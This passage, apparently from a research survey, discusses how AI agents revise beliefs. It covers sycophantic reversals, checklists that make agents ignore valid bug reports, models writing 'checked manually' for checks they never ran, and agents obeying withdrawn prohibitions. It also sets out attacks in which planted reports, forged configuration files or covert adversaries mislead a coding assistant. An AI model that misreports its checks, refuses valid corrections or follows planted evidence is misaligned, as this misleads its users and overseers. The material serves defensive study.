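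Plain retrieval did better than the contract, at 61.5%, because it never showed the model the opposing messages. A designer who can keep messages away from the model while it reads the evidence may not need a gate. The coding assistant could respond to a claim about MongoDB by opening the configuration file in a fresh context that doesn't contain the claim. This won't work when the message itself contains the evidence, or when nobody has written the fact down anywhere else.

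### Recording evidence before reading a complaint

The contract makes the sender responsible for supplying evidence, but an agent often has evidence of its own, such as a test that its code has passed. It can overlook that evidence when a user objects. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) has the agent write a private checklist before it reads the user's next message. The checklist gives the main claims the agent's work depends on, the evidence for each one and a confidence between 0 and 1. It also lists the approaches the agent has ruled out. The idea comes from a book by Annie Duke, who advises people to write down what they believe and how sure they are before they learn how a decision turned out.

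When the message arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and leaves the others alone. Its next step depends on its recorded confidence and on how specific the complaint is.

| Recorded confidence | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault, and revise only if the check finds an error |
| Below 0.5 | Ask one question before editing, if several claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and leave the rest of the work alone |

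Suppose the coding assistant's checklist records "the project uses PostgreSQL" with 0.95 confidence, because this morning's tests ran against a PostgreSQL server. If a user writes "you've got the wrong database", the assistant keeps its code and asks what went wrong. If the user writes that the configuration file now lists MongoDB, the assistant opens the file.

Bui tested the method on five Google Gemini models. In one experiment, the models judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then read a complaint that named no failing case. The complaint lowered their confidence by roughly the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. Without a checklist, the models reversed their judgment on 12.2% of the requirements that the code met. With a checklist, they did so once in 6,130 cases.

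The timing of the record matters a great deal. In another test, the five models defended 15 correct reports against mistaken complaints and received valid corrections to five flawed reports.

| When the agent wrote its record | Correct reports spoiled | Flawed reports fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.7% | 96% |
| After reading the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Before reading it, without confidence figures | 42.7% | 92% |
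| Before reading it, with confidence figures | 12.0% | 92% |

A record written after the complaint barely helped, presumably because the complaint had already influenced what the agent wrote. The confidence figures seem to matter too, but the version without them also used a different revision rule, so the test can't separate the two effects.

A simple instruction to stand firm unless the user gives new evidence sometimes did as well as the full method. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, on one set of code reviews, the instruction alone cut unjustified reversals from 7.6% to 0.7%, while the checklist cut them to 1.7%. The instruction did worse when users reported real bugs in unfinished code. Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after six of 11 valid reports when given the instruction, but edited it after all 11 when given a checklist.

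### What the checklist did to valid complaints

The checklist did make agents less responsive to valid complaints once they had finished and tested their code. Bui had agents submit a solution to a programming task, then gave them a complaint about one requirement. A hidden test showed whether the complaint was justified. In each pair of figures below, the first figure is without the checklist and the second is with it.

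| Model | Valid complaints that led to no edit | Working requirements broken after a mistaken complaint | Tasks passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 55.3% → 71.1% | 21.2% → 9.1% | 3.6% → 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% → 11.8% | 17.0% → 9.4% | 28.2% → 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% → 21.4% | 9.1% → 4.3% | 40.7% → 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% → 38.5% | 16.7% → 0% | 13.5% → 26.4% |

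All four models ignored more valid complaints with the checklist than without it, though each of these figures rests on only 12 to 38 complaints, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Three of the models still passed more tasks at the end because they broke less working code, but Gemini 3.6 Flash passed fewer.

Results also varied in longer coding sessions where users made mistaken complaints. The share of tasks passed rose from 55% to 70% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 30% to 35% with Gemini 4.0 Argon. It fell with the other three models, for example from 45% to 25% with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Bui suggests that smaller models can commit to an unfinished draft too early if they write a checklist before running any tests.

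One remedy is a variant called On-Demand Betting. The agent first gives a single figure for its confidence that the work is complete and correct, and writes the checklist only if the figure is below 0.9. In sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 74% of real bugs with this variant, up from 52%. It also used 85% less checklist text than when it wrote a checklist every turn.

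The checklist also serves as the agent's memory, so it can preserve errors. Bui found that an agent sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into a later checklist as if it were a verified fact. When the models couldn't run a check, they tended to fill the evidence field with phrases such as "checked manually". The checklist may also make an agent overconfident, because it always shows the agent its earlier answer, and Gemma's confidence rose without justification when it could see its own earlier answer. A designer could reduce these problems by having a program fill in the evidence field from test logs, so that a claim without a logged check can't receive high confidence.

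### Testing a lesson before storing it

A checklist records checks the agent has already made, but an agent can also run new checks before it stores a belief. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, apply this to lessons that agents draw from their own experience. They found that lessons stored without testing often helped with similar tasks but did harm where they didn't apply, and that broadly worded lessons did the most harm.

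Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, turns each lesson into a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check that result. The agent then tries the lesson out temporarily on three groups of cases and compares its scores with and without it:

gain = average improvement on cases the lesson should help with

failure rate = share of counterexamples where the lesson lowers the score or doesn't produce the expected result

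damage = average loss on tasks the agent could already do

The agent stores the lesson only if the gain is high enough and both the failure rate and the damage are low enough. If the lesson helps but its failures fall in an identifiable group of cases, the agent narrows the conditions for using it and tests it once more. If the lesson fails again, the agent rejects it.

Suppose a coding assistant's PostgreSQL query to a company's reporting service fails and a MongoDB query works. The assistant proposes the lesson "this project uses MongoDB". More MongoDB queries succeed on the reporting service but fail on the billing service, which still runs on PostgreSQL. The assistant narrows the lesson to "the reporting service uses MongoDB", which passes when tested. Without the failed billing queries, it would have kept the broader lesson and started breaking the billing code.

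Tang and colleagues report a failure rate of 5.0% on counterexamples and damage of 1.3% to existing skills, across tasks that included web browsing and using apps. The gate screens for both directly, so low figures are partly a result of its design. Of the updates the agent stored, 3.6% were harmful.

Tests like these need a fair number of cases to be informative. If a lesson passes ten counterexamples without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To get that limit below 5%, the lesson must pass 59 counterexamples without a failure, and the agent has to attempt each one both with the lesson and without it. The final test should also use new cases, as Tang and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis, because a lesson narrowed to avoid known failures will pass the cases that revealed them.

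The method works only where a program or other outside check can score the result. The assistant can test which database a service uses by sending a query. It has no comparable test for the claim "the finance manager may no longer approve payments", and it should not attempt a payment to find out.

### Judging the pressure as well as the evidence

Some attempts to change a belief contain no false statement that a test could catch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a user who doubts a risky investment. An AI system replies that visionary leaders see such volatility as the price of success. The reply adds no information about the investment, but it may change the user's decision by appealing to their self-image. In another example, a seller uses accounts it controls to bid and comment in an online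 auction to make an item look scarce.

Li and colleagues propose EB-MAS (Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System), which stores beliefs outside the model as a network of linked claims and their evidence. One part of the system proposes changes to this network. Another, the Cognitive Firewall, weighs the evidence for each change against signs, such as pressure to act quickly, that the change exploits a weakness in the agent or user. If the evidence is weak and these signs are strong, the firewall limits or rejects the change. When many agents repeat a claim, the system also checks whether their agreement rests on independent evidence.

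This differs from Alqithami's contract, which treats calm and urgent messages the same when they lack evidence. Taking pressure into account could let an agent accept some informal but honest reports that a strict contract would block. It could also lead the agent to reject true emergencies, because people reporting them tend to write urgently and attach little proof. "Production is down, we've moved to MongoDB, switch now" could come from an attacker or from a developer facing a real outage. Li and colleagues list such false positives among the problems a working system would have to solve. An attacker who knows about the firewall can also write more calmly to try to get past it.

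### A valid document can be false

The common objection to evidence gates is that they check the form and origin of evidence but not its truth. A signature shows that a tool produced a result and that nobody has altered it since, but the tool may have been wrong. In the SciFact experiment, the purely formal rule, which accepted any answer citing a retrieved document, let through 196 of 200 answers, and 132 of those were wrong. The contract was stricter, but 20 of the 51 answers it accepted were wrong. When its validator gave a verdict, it was right only half the time.

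An attacker can also influence which evidence the agent finds. A message might suggest search terms that turn up only documents favouring MongoDB, all of them genuine. Alqithami tested a mild version of this attack by letting the opposing messages shape the search for evidence. This changed all 200 queries, but accuracy under the contract fell only from 53.0% to 52.0%. None of the documents was planted, so the test doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

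Alqithami accepts the objection and offers several partial replies. One is that a gate makes errors easier to trace. If an agent starts with the right answer and later adopts a wrong one, the mistake must lie in one of five places:

- the router didn't apply the update correctly
- it accepted a change that failed the contract's own checks
- a token was out of date or belonged to another task
- a token was false or had the wrong label
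- the update rule was badly designed

An auditor can check most of these from the log, but must independently know the truth to recognise a false token. The reply also helps only after the agent has made the mistake.

Another reply is to require signatures from several validators. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each of five validators, independently of the others, the chance of controlling at least three is about 0.9%. But this calculation assumes that honest validators never sign a false claim, and all five might sign one if they read the same forged file. Alqithami also suggests requiring the agent to search for evidence against a claim before accepting it, but hasn't tested this.

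A designer can do more by weighting each kind of token according to how often its label is right. If the fact-check in the earlier example is right only 60% of the time, its likelihood ratio should be 1.5 instead of four, and it should lower the agent's credence from 0.59 to 0.49, not 0.26. In Alqithami's simulation with 25 agents, the weight stayed at four even when labels were right only half the time and so carried no information. This made the agents' probabilities less accurate than if they had ignored the tokens.

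Where the agent can test a claim directly, it relies less on documents. The coding assistant can query the live database, and the result is harder to fake than a comment or a file. For claims it can't test, a gate protects the assistant only to the extent that acceptable evidence is hard to forge. If the gate accepts a configuration file from any proposed code change, an attacker only needs to write one more file. If it accepts only files that a second developer has reviewed and approved, the attacker also has to get a false file past that developer.

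## What does protection cost when the world has changed?

These protections also slow the coding assistant down when the team really has moved to MongoDB. A daily cap kept it on the wrong database for two days. The Nous memory lost nearly half its accuracy on conflicting reports when true corrections came through a low-trust channel. Statisticians faced the same problem in factories, where inspectors need to notice a faulty machine quickly without stopping production at every odd reading. Their theory of change detection gives the shortest delay any rule can achieve for a given rate of false alarms.

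### The shortest possible delay

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The agent keeps a score for the claim that a fact has changed, and updates it with every report:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + ln likelihood ratio of the report)

The agent revises its belief when the score reaches a threshold h. If sources are right 80% of the time, each report of MongoDB adds ln 4 (about 1.39) to the score, and each report of PostgreSQL subtracts the same amount. The score never falls below zero.

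This floor makes CUSUM suitable for facts that can change. Suppose the assistant has received 100 reports over a year, 80 correctly naming PostgreSQL and 20 mistakenly naming MongoDB. If it treats the fact as fixed and adds up all the reports, it will need about 100 more to return to even odds after the team really moves to MongoDB. Under CUSUM the old reports can't hold the score below zero, so the assistant needs only a handful of new ones to detect the move. The table gives exact averages, assuming that reports are independent and that the score is zero, the worst case, when the team moves.

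| Threshold, in net reports of MongoDB | Average number of reports before a false revision | Average delay after a real move, in reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 36,395 | 11.1 |

Each extra report required makes false revisions about four times rarer, because the mistakes have to outnumber the correct reports by one more. In general, the average time to a false revision grows at least as fast as e^h. The delay grows much more slowly. After a real move, the average report adds 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 to the score, so the delay is roughly h / 0.83. This average gain is the information in each report (its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Together the two facts give

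shortest delay ≈ ln(average number of reports before a false revision) / information per report

An agent that averages 1,000 reports before a false revision takes about 8 reports to revise its belief after a real change. Each further tenfold increase in that average adds about 3 reports to the delay.

When false alarms are rare, no rule can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, as the statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971. He compared rules by their worst case because no single rule gives the shortest average delay for every possible time of change, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure, according to Wang and Xie's *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), which also warns that CUSUM performs worse when the assumed probabilities are wrong.

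Better sources shorten the delay far more than a looser threshold does. If the assistant accepts at most one false revision per 1,000 reports on average, the delay is about 45 reports when sources are right 60% of the time, 8 when they are right 80% of the time, and 2 when they are right 98% of the time.

### Why deception breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that mistakes are random. With a threshold of ten net reports, random mistakes would cause a false revision once in about 2.3 million reports, but an attacker can cause one by planting ten reports in a row. Doubling the threshold from five to ten makes accidental revisions a thousand times rarer but only doubles the number of reports an attacker has to plant.

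Steady lying also removes the favourable trade-off between safety and delay. Suppose half of all incoming reports are planted claims of a move, and the rest come from honest sources that are right 80% of the time. Then 60% of reports name MongoDB even before any move, so the score drifts upwards. To average 1,000 reports before a false revision, the assistant needs a threshold of about 200 net reports, and its delay after a real move rises from 8 reports to about 250.

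Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, proved that when a control centre pools the signals from all its sensors into one CUSUM score, a single dishonest sensor can make the detection delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms rather than its logarithm. They propose running a separate CUSUM for each sensor and raising the alarm only when a second sensor's score reaches the threshold. The delay then grows with the logarithm again, and the method extends to any known maximum number of dishonest sensors below half the total. But with five sensors in their main model, the upper bound on the method's delay grows ten times as fast as the delay of a pooled score when every sensor is honest.

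A more careful attacker can hide the change. Suppose someone takes over a developer's account, and the assistant watches for a rise in that account's error rate. Each report carries 0.83 units of information about the takeover if the attacker raises the rate from 20% to 80%, but only about 0.001 if the attacker raises it to 22%. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) studied attackers who know the detector's limit on false alarms and choose how far to depart from normal behaviour. They proved that such an attacker can make the detection delay grow in proportion to that limit. Small departures do less harm per report, but the attacker has longer to do it.

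### How often an agent should reconsider

CUSUM doesn't account for the time it takes to examine evidence. An agent that has to stop and think loses working time whenever it reconsiders. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) measured this loss using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. "Bold" agents finished each plan before making another, while "cautious" agents replanned after every step. The experiments varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

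Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious agents spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning was fast, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept walking towards targets that had disappeared. When planning was slower, bold agents did better again. Bold agents also improved when they replanned after noticing that their target had disappeared, which suggests that when an agent reconsiders matters as well as how often.

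In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani separates the decision to reopen a question from the decision to change the answer. A test for reopening a question has to take much less effort than thinking it through, or the agent might as well think everything through all the time. The test will therefore sometimes be wrong, since a perfect one would make the fuller deliberation unnecessary. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider a plan whenever an incompatible option looks good enough on a feature the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, someone with tickets for a New York musical might learn that a favourite artist is playing near home. The news justifies thinking again, though the person may still go to New York.

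Cariani's rule concerns plans, but the distinction also applies to beliefs. The coding assistant could reopen the database question whenever the configuration file's modification date changes, which is easy to check. Someone who can change that date at will could waste the assistant's time, but couldn't change its belief without also getting past the fuller examination.

### Evidence that models revise too little

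The experiments on persuasion and conformity found models that gave in too easily. Others show models holding on to beliefs that they should drop.

In *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had models debate moves in Fibonacci Nim, a game in which mathematics identifies the best move. They sampled 20 answers to estimate how likely a model was to choose each move, before and after three rounds of debate. Every move that began with a probability above 0.5 became more likely, whether it was right or wrong. They describe the process with

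new probability = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p₀

where p is the current probability of a move and p₀ its probability before the debate. The first term covers two agents who already agree. The second covers a disagreement, which the move wins with a probability equal to its original popularity. A wrong move that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.74 after three rounds, and a correct move that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.26. The correct argument may be present in the discussion, but in this model its quality makes no difference.

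*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark meant to measure both failures. It has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each, in which a user's opinions sometimes change because of new evidence. The models estimate what the user now believes, so the benchmark tests how well they track another person's beliefs, not how well they revise their own. The table shows two scores for models that could retrieve earlier conversations, where 1 is best.

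| Model | Following real changes | Resisting unsupported drift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that models that are good at following real changes are bad at resisting drift, and vice versa. The top three models fit this pattern, but across all seven models in the study the two scores tend to rise together, and the smallest model is worst at both. The drift score is also flawed because it compares the direction of the model's change with that of the user's. If the user's opinion stayed the same, the model gets a perfect score however far its estimate moved. The study tested models from 2024 and is weak evidence that language models face this trade-off at all.

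*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a benchmark that gives a clearer measurement because a program can compute the right answer at every step. In one task, the model sees sets of three numbers, each set labelled as obeying or breaking a hidden rule, and has to list every candidate rule that still fits. In the other, it lists the faults that could explain readings from an electrical circuit. Some later messages correct earlier evidence, which can bring back candidates the model had ruled out. Others repeat what the model already knows, so its list should stay the same.

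Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed to update correctly after a correction in 60.0% of the number cases and 62.7% of the circuit cases. It also failed to keep a correct list when nothing had changed in 47.0% of the number cases and 43.2% of the circuit cases. These rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as failed if any run contained an error. Failures to update became more common as the gap between the mistake and its correction grew. When the researchers asked models to rank the candidates, the ones a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom, which suggests that the models revised too little and did not just list candidates carelessly.

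Telling the model to track its evidence carefully didn't reliably help, and on the number task it raised failed updates from 60.0% to 69.0%. Training the model with rewards for correct lists worked much better. After training on the number task, its failed updates on that task fell to 8.0% and its failures to stay put fell to 6.0%. On the circuit task, which it hadn't trained on, the figures were 21.4% and 20.0%. Both kinds of error could fall together because the original model was using its evidence poorly. The CUSUM limit applies only to an agent that already makes the best possible use of each report.

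*AGM-Bench* found a similar mix of faults in seven leading models tested on 2,400 invented reasoning problems. The models usually accepted a new statement, as the AGM rule of Success requires, but changed unrelated beliefs and kept retracted information after several revisions.

An agent can also keep an outdated belief because it never looks at the evidence against it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories inherited from earlier work, each linked to its source record. One memory recorded that a discount had lost the company customers and was now prohibited. A newer record withdrew the prohibition. The agents could check the sources of only two memories before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut, and any agent that checked the source of the discount memory would also see the newer record.

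Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the withdrawn prohibition in 77.3% of cases in the first run, and in 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a different business setting. In the first run, they checked the relevant source only about one time in five. All 32 agents that chose to check it while the prohibition was out of date followed the newer record. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to that source, decisions in line with the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150. For ten other models, they rose from 92 of 250 to 247 of 250. The agents were willing to revise but usually checked the wrong source, so a looser threshold for revision would not have helped them. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because Nakayashiki wrote the scenarios and deliberately made the memory stale.

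### Setting the threshold

A designer can ease the trade-off by using different thresholds for different beliefs. Let c be the cost of a false revision, d the cost of each report's delay after a real change, ρ the chance of a change per report, and I the information per report. Using the approximations above, the total cost is lowest at roughly

h = ln((c × I) / (ρ × d))

Suppose a false revision is as bad as a delay of ten reports. If the team changes databases about once in 1,000 reports, the best threshold in the earlier example is six net reports. If it changes once in 50 reports, the best threshold is four. At the lower rate of change, if a false revision is instead as bad as a delay of 1,000 reports because the assistant would rewrite forty files, the best threshold is nine. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of these harms, misjudging one of them by a factor of four shifts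 it by only about one report.

The rate of change needs more care. If the assistant estimates it from the reports it receives, an attacker who plants many claims of change will make the world seem unstable and lower the threshold. The designer can avoid this by setting the rate for each type of fact in advance, or by counting only changes that a person has confirmed.

### Checking instead of waiting

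An assistant can often detect a change sooner by checking directly than by waiting for more reports. Suppose it opens the live configuration file as soon as its score reaches two net reports of MongoDB, adopts whatever the file lists, and resets the score to zero. After a real move, it switches to MongoDB after about 2.8 reports on average, compared with 7.8 under a threshold of five. When nothing has changed, it opens the file about once every 30 reports.

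If the file is wrong 0.5% of the time, and its errors are independent from one check to the next, a false revision occurs about once in 6,000 reports. The assistant is faster and safer than with the threshold of five because it has obtained better evidence. A forged file would be wrong every time, though, and the attacker would need only two planted reports to make the assistant check it.

Checking helps only if the agent picks the right things to check. Nakayashiki found no measurable benefit from adding the date of the latest source record to every memory. Agents could see that several sources had changed but not which change mattered. Telling agents to prioritize memories that restrict one of the available options worked far better. When three of six memories stated restrictions, this instruction raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150,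 with the same two checks.

The rule may not work as well elsewhere. In this test, the outdated restriction was also the one that ruled out the tempting option, so checking the most relevant restriction happened to find it. An agent with hundreds of restrictions in memory could use all its checks on current ones. Allowing more checks also helps. Without the instruction, agents in the original six-memory setting checked the outdated restriction 17.0% of the time with two checks and 88.7% with four.

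### Provisional beliefs

An agent can act on a report partially instead of ignoring it or acting on it fully. It can hold the new belief provisionally and take only actions it can undo, such as running a test query on MongoDB or writing new code that works with either database.

This reduces the harm from being wrong, so the threshold can be lower. If acting provisionally on a false report does a hundredth as much harm as rewriting the files, the best threshold in the earlier example drops from nine net reports to six, and the average delay falls from 14.4 reports to 9.4. The assistant still waits for the higher threshold before doing anything permanent.

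The weak point is judging whether an action can be undone. A test query looks harmless, but if the planted report also supplied the new database's address, the query could send the project's password to the attacker, which can't be undone. A designer therefore needs to list the permitted actions in advance rather than let the agent decide case by case with the suspicious report in its context window.

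### Undoing a bad revision

An agent can revise its beliefs sooner with less risk if it can fully reverse its mistakes. Fully reversing a mistake means restoring the old belief and withdrawing any conclusions the agent drew from the false one. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the project uses MongoDB, it might infer that the nightly PostgreSQL backup is unnecessary and that new developers need MongoDB training. Correcting only the note about the database would leave those two conclusions in memory.

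He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose a memory that records these connections. Their Epistemic State Replication, meant for groups of agents that manage computer systems together, keeps two stores. One is a log of evidence that agents can add to but never alter. The other is a network of beliefs, in which each belief lists the evidence and earlier beliefs it came from. A new belief passes through several stages:

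1. An agent proposes an action and the beliefs that go with it.
2. A group of validators checks that the action is safe.
3. The agent carries out the action, and the system logs the result as evidence.
4. The system adds the new beliefs to the network, with links to what justified them.
5. The validators check that the result is compatible with the other agents' beliefs and with policy.
6. If it passes, the beliefs become final. If it fails, the system rolls them back and repairs or removes whatever depended on them.

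Because the system has a record of every link, it can remove the note about backups without erasing everything else the assistant learned that week. A belief that also has independent support can stay. The alternative is to ask the model to work out the consequences of a correction, and BeliefTrack found that an untrained small model often gets them wrong even with only a few candidates.

He and Yu report fewer follow-on errors in preliminary simulations. The repair depends on complete links, which the system extracts from what the agent had in its context when it acted. If the system misses a link, the conclusion survives the rollback. Repairing the memory also doesn't undo actions in the outside world. If the assistant has already deleted the PostgreSQL backups, the repair can correct its belief about whether it needs them, but it can't recover them.

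### Urgent warnings and authorised corrections

Some messages seem too important to hold up. Suppose the assistant is halfway through an update when a stranger writes that the script is deleting customer records. By the time a second source confirms it, the records may be gone. The case for an exemption rests on the unequal costs of the two mistakes. An agent should stop if

probability that the warning is true × harm avoided > cost of stopping

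If the loss would be 1,000 hours of work and a pause takes one hour, the assistant should pause even if the warning has only a 1 in 500 chance of being true. It can pause without believing the warning, so the exemption can apply to the action and leave the belief under the usual protection. The pause also gives the assistant time to check.

The case against exempting urgent warnings from corroboration is that an attacker can write them too. Someone who sends one every hour could stop the assistant from doing any work. An attacker could also use a warning to request something worse than a pause, such as switching off a monitoring system because it is supposedly compromised. And stopping isn't always safe, since a half-finished update may damage the records it was meant to protect. A narrow exemption meets most of these objections. Under it, a warning may trigger only a pause that the designer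 has prepared, at a point where the work can safely stop, and a person hears about it at once. This doesn't solve repeated false alarms. If the assistant starts to ignore a source after three of them, it may miss a fourth warning that is true, but if it never ignores a source, anyone who can reach the assistant can keep it idle.

Corroboration sometimes makes no sense for corrections from an authorised person. When the head of finance decides that a manager may no longer approve payments, the decision itself makes the claim true, and there may be nobody else to confirm it. Also, if a strict protection against manipulation makes an agent demand a second source before it accepts an instruction from the person responsible for it, that person can't quickly correct its mistakes.

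But an exemption for one person makes that person's account the best target for an attacker. The wording of a message is a poor sign of who sent it. In BeliefTrack, irrelevant messages that claimed authority misled models more than flattery or emotional pressure did. A program therefore has to verify the sender, for example through a confirmation on a second device. If the program lets through a forged message in only 1 of 1,000 cases where the claim is false, a correction that passes the check can have a likelihood ratio of up to 1,000. At that ratio, an assistant that was 99% confident in its old belief becomes about 91% confident in the correction, so a well-verified sender hardly needs an exemption from Bayes' rule.

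A person's authority also covers only some claims. The head of finance can decide who approves payments but can be mistaken about which database the project uses, so the assistant should treat their message about the database as one more report. For decisions within the person's authority, a designer might have the assistant accept new restrictions at once but ask for a second confirmation before removing old ones, since a false restriction usually does less damage than a false permission. The risk, as Nakayashiki's agents show, is that restrictions that are easy to add and hard to remove will pile up, and the agent will keep obeying some of them long after the reason for them has gone.
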